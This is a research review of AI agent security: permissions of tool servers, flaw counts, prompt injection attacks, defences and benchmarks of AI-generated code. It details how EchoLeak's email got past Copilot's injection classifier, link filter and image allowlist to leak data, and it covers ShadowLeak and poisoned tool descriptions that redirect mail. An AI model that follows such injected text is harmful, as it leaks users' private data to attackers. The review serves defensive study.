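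A language model drew up the lists, so they contain some errors. Two researchers wrote lists by hand for 48 servers and agreed with the model on 96.5% of the entries. The team also sent lists to the developers of 96 servers. Most did not answer, but developers accepted 17 of the 21 lists they decided on. One developer said that permission to read all environment variables was too broad, because the server needed only a few. If such broad entries are common, the table understates the excess.

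Other scans support this. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) calls a study of 1,899 tool servers the first on a large scale. That study appears to be by Hasan and colleagues, whom Bühler and colleagues cite for the finding that excess privileges and missing access control are widespread.

Running a weather tool with the user's full rights also raises its score on the Manadhata–Wing metric, even if the number of flaws stays the same. A vendor can reduce the danger from undiscovered flaws by restricting those rights.

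Bühler and colleagues built a sandbox that gives each server only the permissions on its list. It stopped a malicious server from reading a private key and blocked others from contacting addresses that were not on their lists. It could not stop a database injection in a server that needed database access to work. The sandbox added only 0.6 milliseconds on average, but someone has to write the lists and update them as the servers change.

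### Does agent software have more flaws per line?

Flaws per line of code would be a fairer comparison than total flaws, but figures for agents are scarce. Lv and colleagues publish total flaws and lines of code for their five coding agents, but not the ratio. The last column below is calculated from their numbers.

| Agent | Lines of code | Attack paths tested | Confirmed flaws | Flaws per thousand lines |
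|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 38,246 | 19 | 8 | 0.21 |
| MetaGPT | 89,012 | 12 | 6 | 0.07 |
| Goose | 106,905 | 12 | 12 | 0.11 |
| Cline | 193,577 | 16 | 8 | 0.04 |
| Roo-Code | 385,891 | 11 | 10 | 0.03 |

Roo-Code has ten times as much code as Aider but only two more confirmed flaws. Across the five agents, the number of confirmed flaws rises with roughly the 0.1 power of code size. The increase is probably this small because the larger agents got no more testing than the smaller ones, not because size hardly matters. The tool tried between 11 and 19 attack paths on each agent, and it could not confirm more flaws than it had paths.

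The five agents together have 0.05 confirmed flaws per thousand lines, about a third of the density of published flaws in Tomcat. The agents' figure comes from one tool that spent about 40 minutes on each program, while Tomcat's comes from years of public reports, so the lower density is not evidence that agents are safer.

Results also vary between tools that examine the same program. Lv and colleagues compared three on Aider and on Langflow, a framework for building agents:

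| Testing tool | Confirmed flaws in Langflow | Confirmed flaws in Aider |
|---|---|---|
| AgentLens | 11 | 8 |
| AgentFuzz | 3 | 0 |
| Agent Audit | 0 | 3 |

Langflow looks like the worse program in AgentFuzz's results and the better one in Agent Audit's. The researchers built AgentLens themselves, so they had every reason to set it up well. Even so, the table gives reason not to rank two frameworks by the flaws that different teams have found in them.

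Advisory counts have the same problem on a larger scale. To test their tool, Lv and colleagues collected 20 CVEs that affect OpenClaw version 2026.3.8. They chose only flaws that they could reproduce on Linux and that had clear consequences, so the full number may be higher. OpenClaw looks much worse than OpenSSL, a mature library that averaged about 14 CVEs a year between 2010 and 2020.

But CVE totals differed by a factor of 25 even between OpenSSL and its fork LibreSSL, so this comparison shows little by itself. The 20 CVEs show that this version of OpenClaw had many real flaws, but not that it had more per line than an established library had at the same age.

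Popularity also affects the advisory counts, though not in a simple way. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues started with 89 applications that each had more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, and all 21 application advisories came from ten of them. Wu and colleagues found flaws in 19 of the 20 popular applications they tested, so the other 79 were probably not all free of flaws. Open WebUI, an application with 104,000 stars, had three advisories, while the engine vLLM had 18 with half as many stars.

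The newness of tool servers can raise or lower the number of flaws found so far. MCP is only two years old, and the median flaw in OpenBSD's original code survived longer than that, so most flaws in today's tool servers may still be undiscovered.

AI tools have made searching for flaws much faster. AgentLens found almost nine flaws per agent in 40 minutes, and ChainFuzzer confirmed about 18 per application in 3.4 hours. When people run such tools on a young project, it can collect as many advisories in a week as an older one did in years. Another project with similar code may have none because nobody has run a tool on it.

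A comparison group would remove much of this uncertainty. Kumar and colleagues could have run the same scanners over ordinary Python web services of similar age and popularity. If 86% of those services also raised alerts, the tool servers' rate would be normal for young Python code. If only 40% did, tool servers would have a problem beyond what is usual for such code.

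## Does prompt injection add surface that code measures miss?

Running the same scanners over tool servers and ordinary web services would show which have more coding errors, but it would miss prompt injection, which needs no coding error. A mail assistant's search and sending tools can work as their programmers intended and still send a private file to a stranger, because the model picks the file and the recipient after reading the stranger's email.

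### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. For the mail assistant, that sequence mixes instructions from the vendor and the user with the text of Priya's last message. The vendor can label the message as untrusted, but the label is only more text, and the model may not act on it.

Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection because a program can send the query and the user's text to the database separately. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns developers not to expect an equally complete fix for prompt injection. A language model has no separate channel for data, so filters and training can make an attack less likely to work but may never rule it out. David C calls the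 model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that an outsider can persuade to misuse its privileges.

An attacker can therefore try to give the assistant instructions through any email, web page, shared document or tool description it reads. Adding an assistant to a mail program may not raise the count of entry points, because the program already read strangers' emails. But those emails could harm the program only through an error in its code, while with the assistant they can lead to anything its tools allow. David C advises designers to plan for the worst that an attacker with direct access to those tools could do.

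### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak an organisation's private data. Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711. The attack exposed whatever Copilot could retrieve for the employee who received the email. The attacker needed no account, and the employee did not have to click anything.

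The attack got past each of Microsoft's several defences. A classifier checked incoming text for injected instructions, but the researchers had worded their email as an ordinary business request to a human reader. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, its retrieval step put the email into the same prompt as internal documents. The model followed the email's instructions and wrote an answer containing an image whose web address included private data. A filter that removed external links missed the format the researchers used.

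The employee's app then tried to load the image automatically, which would send the data to whoever owned the address. The app accepted images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch pages from other addresses, so the request went out through that service.

Copilot could not send emails itself, so applying the leak-route calculation to its list of tools would have revealed no way for data to get out. A route existed because the app displayed images.

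Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and customers did not have to do anything. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft recently began removing such links and images from incoming external content, and it reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

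Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from an AI system in production, but it was a researchers' demonstration. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a close predecessor, a flaw in the same product from February 2024, in which an email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link. The data leaked only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, and six months later Aim Security had found another way to extract data.

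A conventional code review could have found the incomplete link filter and the overly permissive Teams service. It probably would not have flagged the entry point, because the product was designed to put a stranger's email and internal files into one prompt.

A similar attack, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The attacker hid instructions in an email for the agent to look for sensitive data and visit a web address with that data in it. The request came from the agent's servers, so a company that monitored only its own computers might not have seen it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

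### Poisoned tool descriptions

An attacker can also put instructions in a tool's description, since the model reads every description before choosing a tool. Suppose the mail assistant's user adds a weather server whose tool description falsely states that all outgoing mail must go through a certain address. When the user asks the assistant to send Priya her contract, the assistant sends it to that address, even though the weather tool never runs and the sending tool works correctly.

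In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks with 353 real tools from 45 working servers. In each of 1,348 cases, they added one poisoned description alongside a server's legitimate tools, gave the agent an ordinary request and recorded which tools it tried to call. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent called a legitimate tool to do the harm.

The attacks succeeded in 36.5% of valid responses on average across 20 model settings, and in 72.8% for the most vulnerable model, OpenAI's o1-mini. Even the model that refused most often did so outright in under 3% of cases. More capable models were often easier to attack, which Wang and colleagues attribute to these models being better at following instructions. All the models tested are now old, and in practice the attacker would first have to get the user to connect the malicious server. The wording of the attack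 also mattered a great deal, as text from earlier benchmarks almost never worked when the researchers pasted it into tool descriptions.

Scanning an MCP server before installing it gives limited protection. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) reports that existing scanners did not protect sufficiently against malicious servers built for the study, which covered 12 types of attack.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *PACE* why checking the code can't be enough. They imagine two add-ons with identical code that sends whatever text the model supplies. One add-on's description tells the model to fill in a fixed template, and the other's tells it to copy a password. Every code-based measure, including lines, complexity, dependencies and flaws, gives both add-ons the same score. Li and colleagues prove that a checker with the same evidence for both can't safely exempt either from monitoring.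 A checker that reads the descriptions has more evidence, but an attacker can reword them.

### How often attacks succeed on 2026 models

Researchers usually measure prompt injection by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Early benchmarks used fixed collections of attacks. In 2024, InjecAgent tested agents in a single simulated step, and AgentDojo added multi-step tasks in which earlier actions affect later ones. WASP added tests for web agents in 2025.

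A fixed set of attacks can make a model look much safer than it is. *IterInject* (2026) started with 248 InjecAgent cases and rewrote each attack based on the model's responses. The middle column below is calculated from the published totals.

| Model | Successes with the starting text | Successes after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 1 of 248 | 86 (35%) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5 of 248 | 150 (60%) |
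| Qwen3.5-27B | 5 of 248 | 162 (65%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 8 of 248 | 237 (96%) |

Across the four models, the success rate was 2% before rewriting and 64% after it.

The strongest closed models do much better against attacks written for other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results on a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on many models. The attacks came from public competitions of the kind described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). An attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of succeeding at least once against Fable 5.1, compared with 4.8% against Claude Opus 5 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another company. Most of the others were between 24% and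 53%.

A 1% success rate still matters because attackers can reuse an attack with almost no effort. Fable 5.1's rate for a single attempt was 0.1%. If that rate carried over to real use, an attacker who sent one such email to a thousand inboxes might expect about one success.

Anthropic also reports tests in which the attacker had practised on the same scenarios. These are the results for Fable 5.1:

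| Test | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts with safeguards | Scenarios with a success, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer through its screen | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Using a web browser | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

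The attacker had 10 attempts per scenario in the browser test and 200 in the others. The safeguards scan what the model reads for injected instructions, and in the browser test they also block dangerous tool calls. Anthropic considers the stronger coding attacker unrealistically powerful, since real attackers rarely know the exact task and risk being caught if they keep trying. The result is still a reason not to treat the 1% as a limit on what a determined attacker could achieve.

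The coding results also depended on software around the model. In the stronger attacker's test, a safeguard against cyberattack requests sent about 64% of requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded only on that model's responses, and never on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The safeguard may have sent Opus 4.8 the more dangerous requests, so the two groups aren't strictly comparable. But the test suggests that adding a safeguard against one kind of misuse can expose users to another.

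Newer models are not always more robust. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were worse at blocking prompt injection than before, and that the documentation for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows comparable declines. Fable 5.1 then improved on Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.2 in November.

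### Does the surface grow with each tool or data source?

None of these success rates shows how much an extra tool adds to the risk. To measure that, a tester would have to keep the model, the tasks and the attacker the same and change only the number of tools or data sources. MCPTox comes close, because it adds a single tool to a working agent. It shows that one added tool can make the existing tools dangerous, but not whether a tenth would increase the risk as much as the first.

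*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) varied where in a chain of tool calls the malicious text appeared. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded in 12 of 20 trials when the text was in the first tool's result, 4 of 20 for the second, 2 of 20 for the third, and none for the fourth or fifth. The paper treats only the first three positions as part of the agent's normal sequence, so the zeros may come partly from runs that ended before the agent read the text. These are small samples from a single old model, but if the pattern holds for newer models, a source the agent reads late in a task adds less risk than one it reads at the start.

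Repeated attempts give another rough indication of how risk grows with the number of hostile documents. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.4% of the time with one attempt and 4.8% with 15, a 12-fold increase. If the attempts were independent, the rate after 15 would be 5.8%. If 15 hostile documents behave like 15 attempts, the risk at these low rates grows almost in proportion to the number of documents. The growth must level off when the rate for one attempt is already high. Only sources that an attacker can write to matter, so connecting the assistant to a price list that only the vendor can edit should add very little risk.

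The type of interface can matter more than the number of sources. VentureBeat reported that none of 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment, while attacks through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. In tests of Fable 5.1 with a practised attacker, attacks succeeded far more often in coding than through a graphical interface. The scenarios and attackers differed, so neither result shows that one interface is inherently safer.

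### Defences that limit what an injection can do

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in untrusted text, or they can limit what happens when it follows them. Training applies to every task and takes no tools away, but an attacker can keep trying. If training halved the success rate per attempt from 50% to 25%, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts would fall only from 99.9% to 94%.

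A warning in the prompt is an even weaker defense. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) measured how often an open model followed injected instructions with and without such a warning, then used those rates in a simulation. In the simulation, the warning lowered the attacker's chance of success within ten attempts from 99.8% to 99.5%. The model has only 1.5 billion parameters, so a leading model would probably follow the warning more often.

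One way to limit the damage is to separate data from control by having the assistant plan its steps from the user's request before it reads anything untrusted. For Priya's contract, the plan would be to read her message, take the document's name from it, find that document and send it to her saved address. Her message can affect which document the assistant picks, but it can't add a step or change the recipient. An attacker who had taken over Priya's account could still ask for the wrong contract. The method also restricts what users can ask for, since the assistant can't plan ahead for a request such as "do whatever Priya asks in her email".

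Least privilege means giving the assistant only the permissions its task requires. David C endorses a strict version in which a model that reads someone's text has no more privileges than that person. An assistant that had read a stranger's email could do only what the stranger could do, so it couldn't search the user's files. This is very safe, but it prevents the assistant from doing much of what people want it for.

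PACE is less restrictive because it tracks the source of each part of a tool call, such as the user, a web page or another tool, and checks the call just before it runs. It also works out from the user's request alone which actions the user has authorised. If a stranger's email leads the assistant to try to send a file to a new address, PACE can block the call because the user never authorised that recipient.

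Li and colleagues tested the PACE defence on eight benchmarks with models from three families. PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons with other defences and tied for lowest in 14. It reduced agents' task completion rate by at most three percentage points. Most of the security came from checking whether the user had authorised an action.

The tested version of PACE can let through some calls that one part of PACE has blocked, so it lacks some of the guarantees proved for a stricter version. An attacker that adapted to PACE failed on all 30 of its targets, but with so few targets the true success rate could still be about 10%. PACE also needs a description of what each tool can do, and its check for leaked secrets can miss one that the model has paraphrased. The loss in everyday use may be more than three points, because a vague request like "deal with my inbox" gives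 PACE little information about what the user has authorised.

Few other defences have been tested so extensively. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources and found 660 cases in which a source linked a defence to a particular attack. Researchers had tested only 278 of these pairings, and the review rated protection as strong in 32. Only 11% of the defences it catalogued were meant to contain an attack that had already got through.

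### Why CVE counts and research counts miss much of this

A prompt injection can get a CVE number when somebody finds a particular route through a particular product, as happened with EchoLeak. Even then, experts may disagree about its severity. Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5.

The finding that a model played a part in only 7% of vulnerabilities in AI components is a poor guide to how much of the risk comes from prompt injection, because a CVE describes something a vendor can fix, and a model's general tendency to follow injected text has no single fix. After Microsoft closed the EchoLeak route, Copilot might still follow instructions in the next email, but the CVE catalogue doesn't record that chance. The MCPTox attacks need no flaw in any of the 45 legitimate servers, so there may be no CVE to list for them either. Replacing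 Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 would cut the attacker's chance of success on the Gray Swan benchmark from 6.5% to 1.0% without changing the vendor's CVE count. Connecting the assistant to a public web forum would also leave the count unchanged, although any member could then try to give it instructions.

Research papers have the opposite bias. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. It found that 56 of them (66%) covered the "perception layer", where an agent takes in text and other input. This layer includes prompt injection. Only four (4.7%) covered the "action layer", where the agent calls tools and runs code. These are shares of papers, not of flaws, and a paper could count towards more than one layer.

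Hossain and colleagues attribute the gap to convenience, since testing prompt injection requires only access to a model, while testing the action layer requires a working agent. The 4.7% may be too low, because the review's own table cites nine studies of action-layer attacks, which would be about 11% of the papers.

Truong-Le and colleagues, whose review runs to July 2026, found that attacks on tools, MCP and the action layer formed the largest group, at 70 of 284 distinct attacks. Prompt injection accounted for only 57 attacks but appeared in 38 papers, compared with 21 for the larger group. The two reviews differ partly because they sort attacks differently. Truong-Le and colleagues count a poisoned tool description as an attack on tools, whereas Hossain and colleagues class malicious instructions from outside sources as a perception problem.

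## Is AI-generated code more vulnerable than human-written code?

The largest comparison from real projects suggests that AI-generated code has fewer scanner alerts per line than human-written code, though about as many serious ones. But developers with AI tools write more code, so the total number of flaws can rise even if each line is safer.

### Flaws per line and total flaws

Suppose the mail program's engineers write 50,000 new lines a year with 0.2 flaws per thousand lines, which makes 10 flaws. With a coding model they write 100,000 lines, and the density falls by 20% to 0.16. They now add 16 flaws a year, or 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 times as many as before. To keep the total at 10, the density would have to halve. (This assumes that flaws grow roughly in proportion to code, as they do in most of the studies of program size.)

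Flaw density can also mislead when a model writes shorter code. Improta and colleagues found that AI-generated functions had about half as many lines as the human versions. If a model does in 10 lines what a person does in 20, and each version has one flaw, the model's code has twice the flaw density but the user is no worse off. Flaws per task would be the better measure in that case. Neither measure includes flaws that arrive through packages, such as malicious packages that attackers register under names invented by models.

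### The early experiments

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot 89 programming scenarios in which a careless answer would be insecure. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it produced were vulnerable. No people did the same tasks, so the study does not show whether a human would have done better.

Two user studies compared programmers with and without an AI assistant, and their results differed. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) found that participants with an assistant wrote less secure answers to most of the tasks and were more likely to believe their answers were secure. In *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2023), 58 students wrote a shopping-list program in C, and those with an assistant introduced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than those without.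 Both studies used models that are long obsolete.

### What current benchmarks count as insecure

The benchmarks most quoted today differ in their tasks and in their methods for identifying insecure code. In *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler et al., 2025), a model builds the server side of a web application. In SusVibes, introduced in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2025), a coding agent is given a feature request for a real Python project; these projects average 236,000 lines of code. For its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), Veracode, which sells code scanners, had models complete short functions.

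| Benchmark | Tasks | What counts as insecure | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | 392 | A prepared attack works against the running application | None; the ranking lists only models |
| SusVibes | 186 | The code fails tests based on the project's later security fix | People first wrote a flawed version for every task |
| Veracode | 80 | Veracode's scanner reports one of four types of flaw | None |

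A successful attack is better evidence of a vulnerability than a scanner alert, partly because scanners' accuracy varies between programming languages, as von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) explain in *AutoBaxBuilder*. But BaxBench's prepared attacks can miss flaws, so its scores are upper limits on security.

According to *BaxBench*'s website, 62% of the best model's applications either did not work or had a vulnerability when the benchmark appeared in 2025. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of the working applications. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports an October 2026 run in which 26 of 28 applications worked and 17 of those resisted the attacks. That is 61% of all the applications, compared with 38% for the best model in 2025. But the newer run used one programming framework instead of the original 14. The security tests also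 failed to finish for five applications, so the number of secure ones could be lower.

### Scores on SusVibes

In the original SusVibes study, the best agent, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57% of the tasks and working, secure code for 11.8%. One failure was in a function that checks passwords for the web framework Django. In certain cases, the agent's version returned immediately, while the secure version does dummy work to take the usual amount of time. An attacker could measure the difference in response time to find out which usernames exist.

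Endor Labs, a security company, now runs a version of SusVibes on new agents. The table combines scores from *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) with one older result from the company's *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. The last column is the third column divided by the second.

| Model | Working code | Working and secure code | Secure share of working code |
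|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

AI-generated code has become much more secure since Sonnet 4, but the three best models are nearly tied in the last column. Fable 5.1 beats Opus 5 because more of its code works, not because its working code is more often secure.

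Results also depend on the software around the model. Endor Labs found that Fable 5 scored 29% for working and secure code with the agent Cursor, compared with about 20% with Claude Code. The real fixes are public, so the company excludes answers that a model evidently remembered from its training data.

Ordinary tests rarely catch the failures. In one task, taken from the Vyper compiler, the flaw came from storing an array's length before copying its contents, and Haynes points out that code with this flaw still passes every functional test. If a reviewer spent half an hour on each patch at $100 an hour, reading all 156 of Fable 5.1's working patches to find the 67 secure ones would cost about $7,800, while producing them cost $672. Endor Labs sells tools that address this problem, so it has an interest in the conclusion, though the test scores do not depend on the assumed review costs.

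These results do not show that people write safer code than agents. Every SusVibes task is based on code that a human programmer once committed with a vulnerability, so the original programmers would score zero. Suppose programmers avoid a flaw in 95% of comparable features. A benchmark built only from the other 5% would contain tasks where flaws are unusually easy to introduce, and an agent could fail most of them while matching programmers on the 95% left out. A fair comparison would require other programmers to do the same tasks without knowing about the flaws.

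*SecureVibeBench* (2026) also draws its tasks from known vulnerabilities, using 105 places in C and C++ projects where a flaw first entered the code. The best agent produced code that was both correct and secure for 23.8% of the tasks. Choosing tasks this way has the same effect on the comparison with people.

### Why Veracode's pass rate has barely moved

Veracode reported that about 55% of AI-generated code passed its security test in spring 2026, almost the same as two years earlier. *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports a July average of 56% and a top score of 68%, from GPT-5.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70% in August, but some earlier GPT-5 models had already scored 70–72%, so even the best results have hardly changed.

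The average hides very different results for the four types of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Share of code that passed |
|---|---|
| Weak encryption | 86% |
| Database injection | 82% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% |
| Log injection | 13% |

Log injection means writing a user's text to a log without removing characters that could be used to forge an entry. Veracode's overall pass rate would have been about 84% if it had tested only the first two types, and about 14% if it had tested only the last two. The 55% therefore depends heavily on the choice of tasks and is not an estimate of how much AI-generated code in use is vulnerable.

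Progress can also be limited to one language. According to Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn't a Uniformly Safer Model*, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 85% of the Python tasks, up from 70% for GPT-5.5, but results for C# and Java did not improve. Veracode tests a model by itself, with no instruction to write secure code. Endor Labs tests agents that can inspect a project and run its code, and that are told to follow good security practice. This difference may partly explain why scores rose on SusVibes but not on Veracode's tests.

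### Agents copy flaws from nearby code

The number of flaws an agent adds also depends on the code already in the project. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same task twice and changed only the security of similar code elsewhere in the project.

For 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects, the researchers removed a piece of code where a memory error had once occurred and asked the agent to write it again. One version of the project had a similar function that checked the length of its input before using it, and the other had the same function without the check. The researchers then ran an input known to trigger the original error.

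GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91% of attempts when similar existing code was secure, but in only 42% when it was insecure. Across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the average difference was 35 percentage points. In a second experiment, agents built a web application alongside unrelated ones. When the unrelated applications were insecure, the share of new applications that were both correct and secure fell by an average of 3.4 percentage points. When they were secure, it rose by 4.4.

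The agents often knew enough to avoid the flaw. When the researchers asked them to review their own vulnerable code, they identified the flaw in 70% of cases. When asked to explain the code, they said in 77% of cases that they had followed another part of the project. These explanations may not give the true cause, but the experiment itself shows that the surrounding code led the agents to write the flaw. Telling agents to be careful with existing code reduced the copying but did not stop it, and telling them to match the project's style increased it.

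For the mail program, repairing an old flaw could therefore prevent several new ones. If the old attachment code lacks a length check, an agent that writes a similar function for the assistant may leave the check out too. People also copy from nearby code, and the study had no human group, so it does not show that agents do it more. The 20 tasks also come from only five projects, and in each one the researchers had already found similar code that could serve as a bad example.

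### Comparisons in real repositories

Field studies look at code that people decided to keep, after any review and editing. In the largest comparison, *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and identified the function or file each comment referred to.

They then matched each piece of AI code with up to two pieces of human code from the same project and in the same language, where possible from a nearby folder and of similar length. The human code dated from before the project's first known use of AI. This left 36,855 AI-generated functions and other small units, and 7,471 whole files. The scanner CodeQL gave these results:

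| Alerts per thousand lines | AI code | Human code | AI relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 10.04 | 13.56 | 26% lower |
| High-risk alerts | 0.514 | 0.520 | 1% lower |

Most of AI code's advantage in the first row comes from alerts about unused code, which have little to do with security. The two most common alerts are of this kind, and they made up 45% of the alerts for AI code and 51% for human code. Without them, the densities would be about 5.6 for AI code and 6.6 for human code, a difference of 16%. The two groups are practically equal in the second row, which matters more to an attacker.

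This is better evidence than the benchmarks on whether AI code is worse in practice, because it compares AI and human code from the same projects. But people who label their AI code may be unusually careful. In a check of 100 functions labelled as AI-generated, 13 were not, which would make any real difference between the groups look smaller. The data end in December 2025 and come mostly from ChatGPT, so they are weaker evidence about agents that build a whole application without anyone reading the code.

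Developers also changed the AI code somewhat more often than the matched human code over the next 90 days, and were slightly more likely to follow it with a fix, though not necessarily for a security problem. Mao and colleagues found that a small number of changes accounted for most of the extra work.

### Conflicting results by language

Improta and colleagues got different results using AI versions written from descriptions of the human functions. The AI-generated Python and Java had more security alerts than the human code, and more severe ones, while the AI-generated C had fewer severe alerts. Mao and colleagues found almost the reverse for high-risk alerts, with AI code having fewer than human code in Python and Java and more in C.

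One possible reason is that Improta and colleagues tested raw output, whereas the other study tested code that developers had chosen to keep. The two teams also used different scanners and different mixes of models. The AI functions were about half as long as the human ones, so their higher number of alerts in Python means an even larger gap per line, while their advantage in C may come partly from being shorter. Mao and colleagues removed most of this effect by matching the lengths.

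Improta and colleagues also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 especially difficult tasks. The scanner reported a security problem in about a third of the answers. The rate for ordinary work should be lower, because the researchers picked tasks that tended to produce such problems.

Other field studies don't include human-written code for comparison. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a scan by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 files that developers had attributed to AI. The scan found at least one weakness in 12.1% of them. Judging whether that rate is high would require a similar scan of human-written files from the same projects.

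### Where "2.74 times" and "10 times" come from

The security company Cynet and many others repeat the claim that AI-generated code has 2.74 times as many vulnerabilities as human code. The figure comes from CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Its *State of AI vs Human Code Generation* report (2025) compared 470 pull requests (proposed code changes) from open-source projects, 320 of them written with AI and 150 apparently by people alone.

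The 2.74 ratio is for cross-site scripting, the type of security problem with the largest difference. For security problems of all kinds, the ratio was about 1.6. CodeRabbit counted problems reported by its own review tool, not confirmed vulnerabilities. It counted them per pull request, so if the AI pull requests were longer, the ratio per line would be smaller. Cross-site scripting can occur in only some programs, and the sample had 150 human pull requests, so a few more cases among them could have changed the 2.74 considerably.

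The "10 times" figure comes from *4x Velocity, 10x Vulnerabilities*, a 2025 report by another vendor, Apiiro. The report found that AI-generated code at large companies was adding more than 10,000 new security findings a month by June 2025, about ten times as many as six months earlier. This compares AI code with earlier AI code, not with human code. The number would have risen just as much if the companies had produced ten times as much AI code of the same quality.

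The four in the title comes from comparing developers who use AI with those who don't, while the ten comes from comparing two dates, so dividing ten by four doesn't show that each change became 2.5 times as risky. The CodeRabbit figure is weak evidence that AI code had more flaws per change in 2025. The Apiiro figure is evidence that the total number of flaws grew, but not that AI code differed in quality.

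### The Vibe Security Radar

Scanner alerts may not turn out to be real vulnerabilities, so researchers at Georgia Tech started with published vulnerabilities and traced them to whoever wrote the code. Their Vibe Security Radar collects security advisories and finds the change that fixed each flaw. It then uses the project's history to find the earlier change that last touched the faulty lines, and searches that change for signs of about 40 AI tools, such as a line naming Claude Code as co-author. A language model then assesses whether the earlier change caused the flaw.

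By 20 March 2026, the project had confirmed 74 cases among 43,849 advisories, The Register reported in *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. Four days later, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* page listed 78 among 46,831. The monthly count rose from six in January to 15 in February and 35 in March. According to Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, 39 of the first 74 cases were rated high or critical.

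The rise is partly due to more people using tools that leave a signature. Claude Code accounted for 27 of the 35 cases in March, but it normally leaves a signature, while Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace. One project, the agent framework OpenClaw, accounted for about 20 of the 74 total cases, and its developers rely heavily on AI to write its code.

The tracing step is a weak point. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) notes that tools of this type often fail to find the change that introduced a vulnerability. For example, if a programmer forgot a permission check, the fix only adds lines, so there is no faulty line to trace. The method can therefore miss flaws that AI introduced, or attribute a flaw to AI when it only moved the faulty line.

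### Is AI code 24 times safer?

The 74 cases are 0.17% of the advisories, while Claude Code alone appeared in more than 4% of public commits (recorded code changes) on GitHub. If AI code were as flawed as other code, one might expect it to account for about 4% of the advisories too. The 0.17% share is about 24 times smaller, which seems to suggest that AI code is that much safer.

Hanqing Zhao, the project's founder, rejects this reading. Zhao told The Register that finding no sign of AI in the other advisories does not establish that they are human-written, and that the low number "reflects detection blind spots, not superior AI code quality." OpenClaw, for example, had more than 300 advisories, but its developers had removed most traces of the tools they used. Zhao also considers such a large safety advantage implausible, which is a reasonable prior but not evidence.

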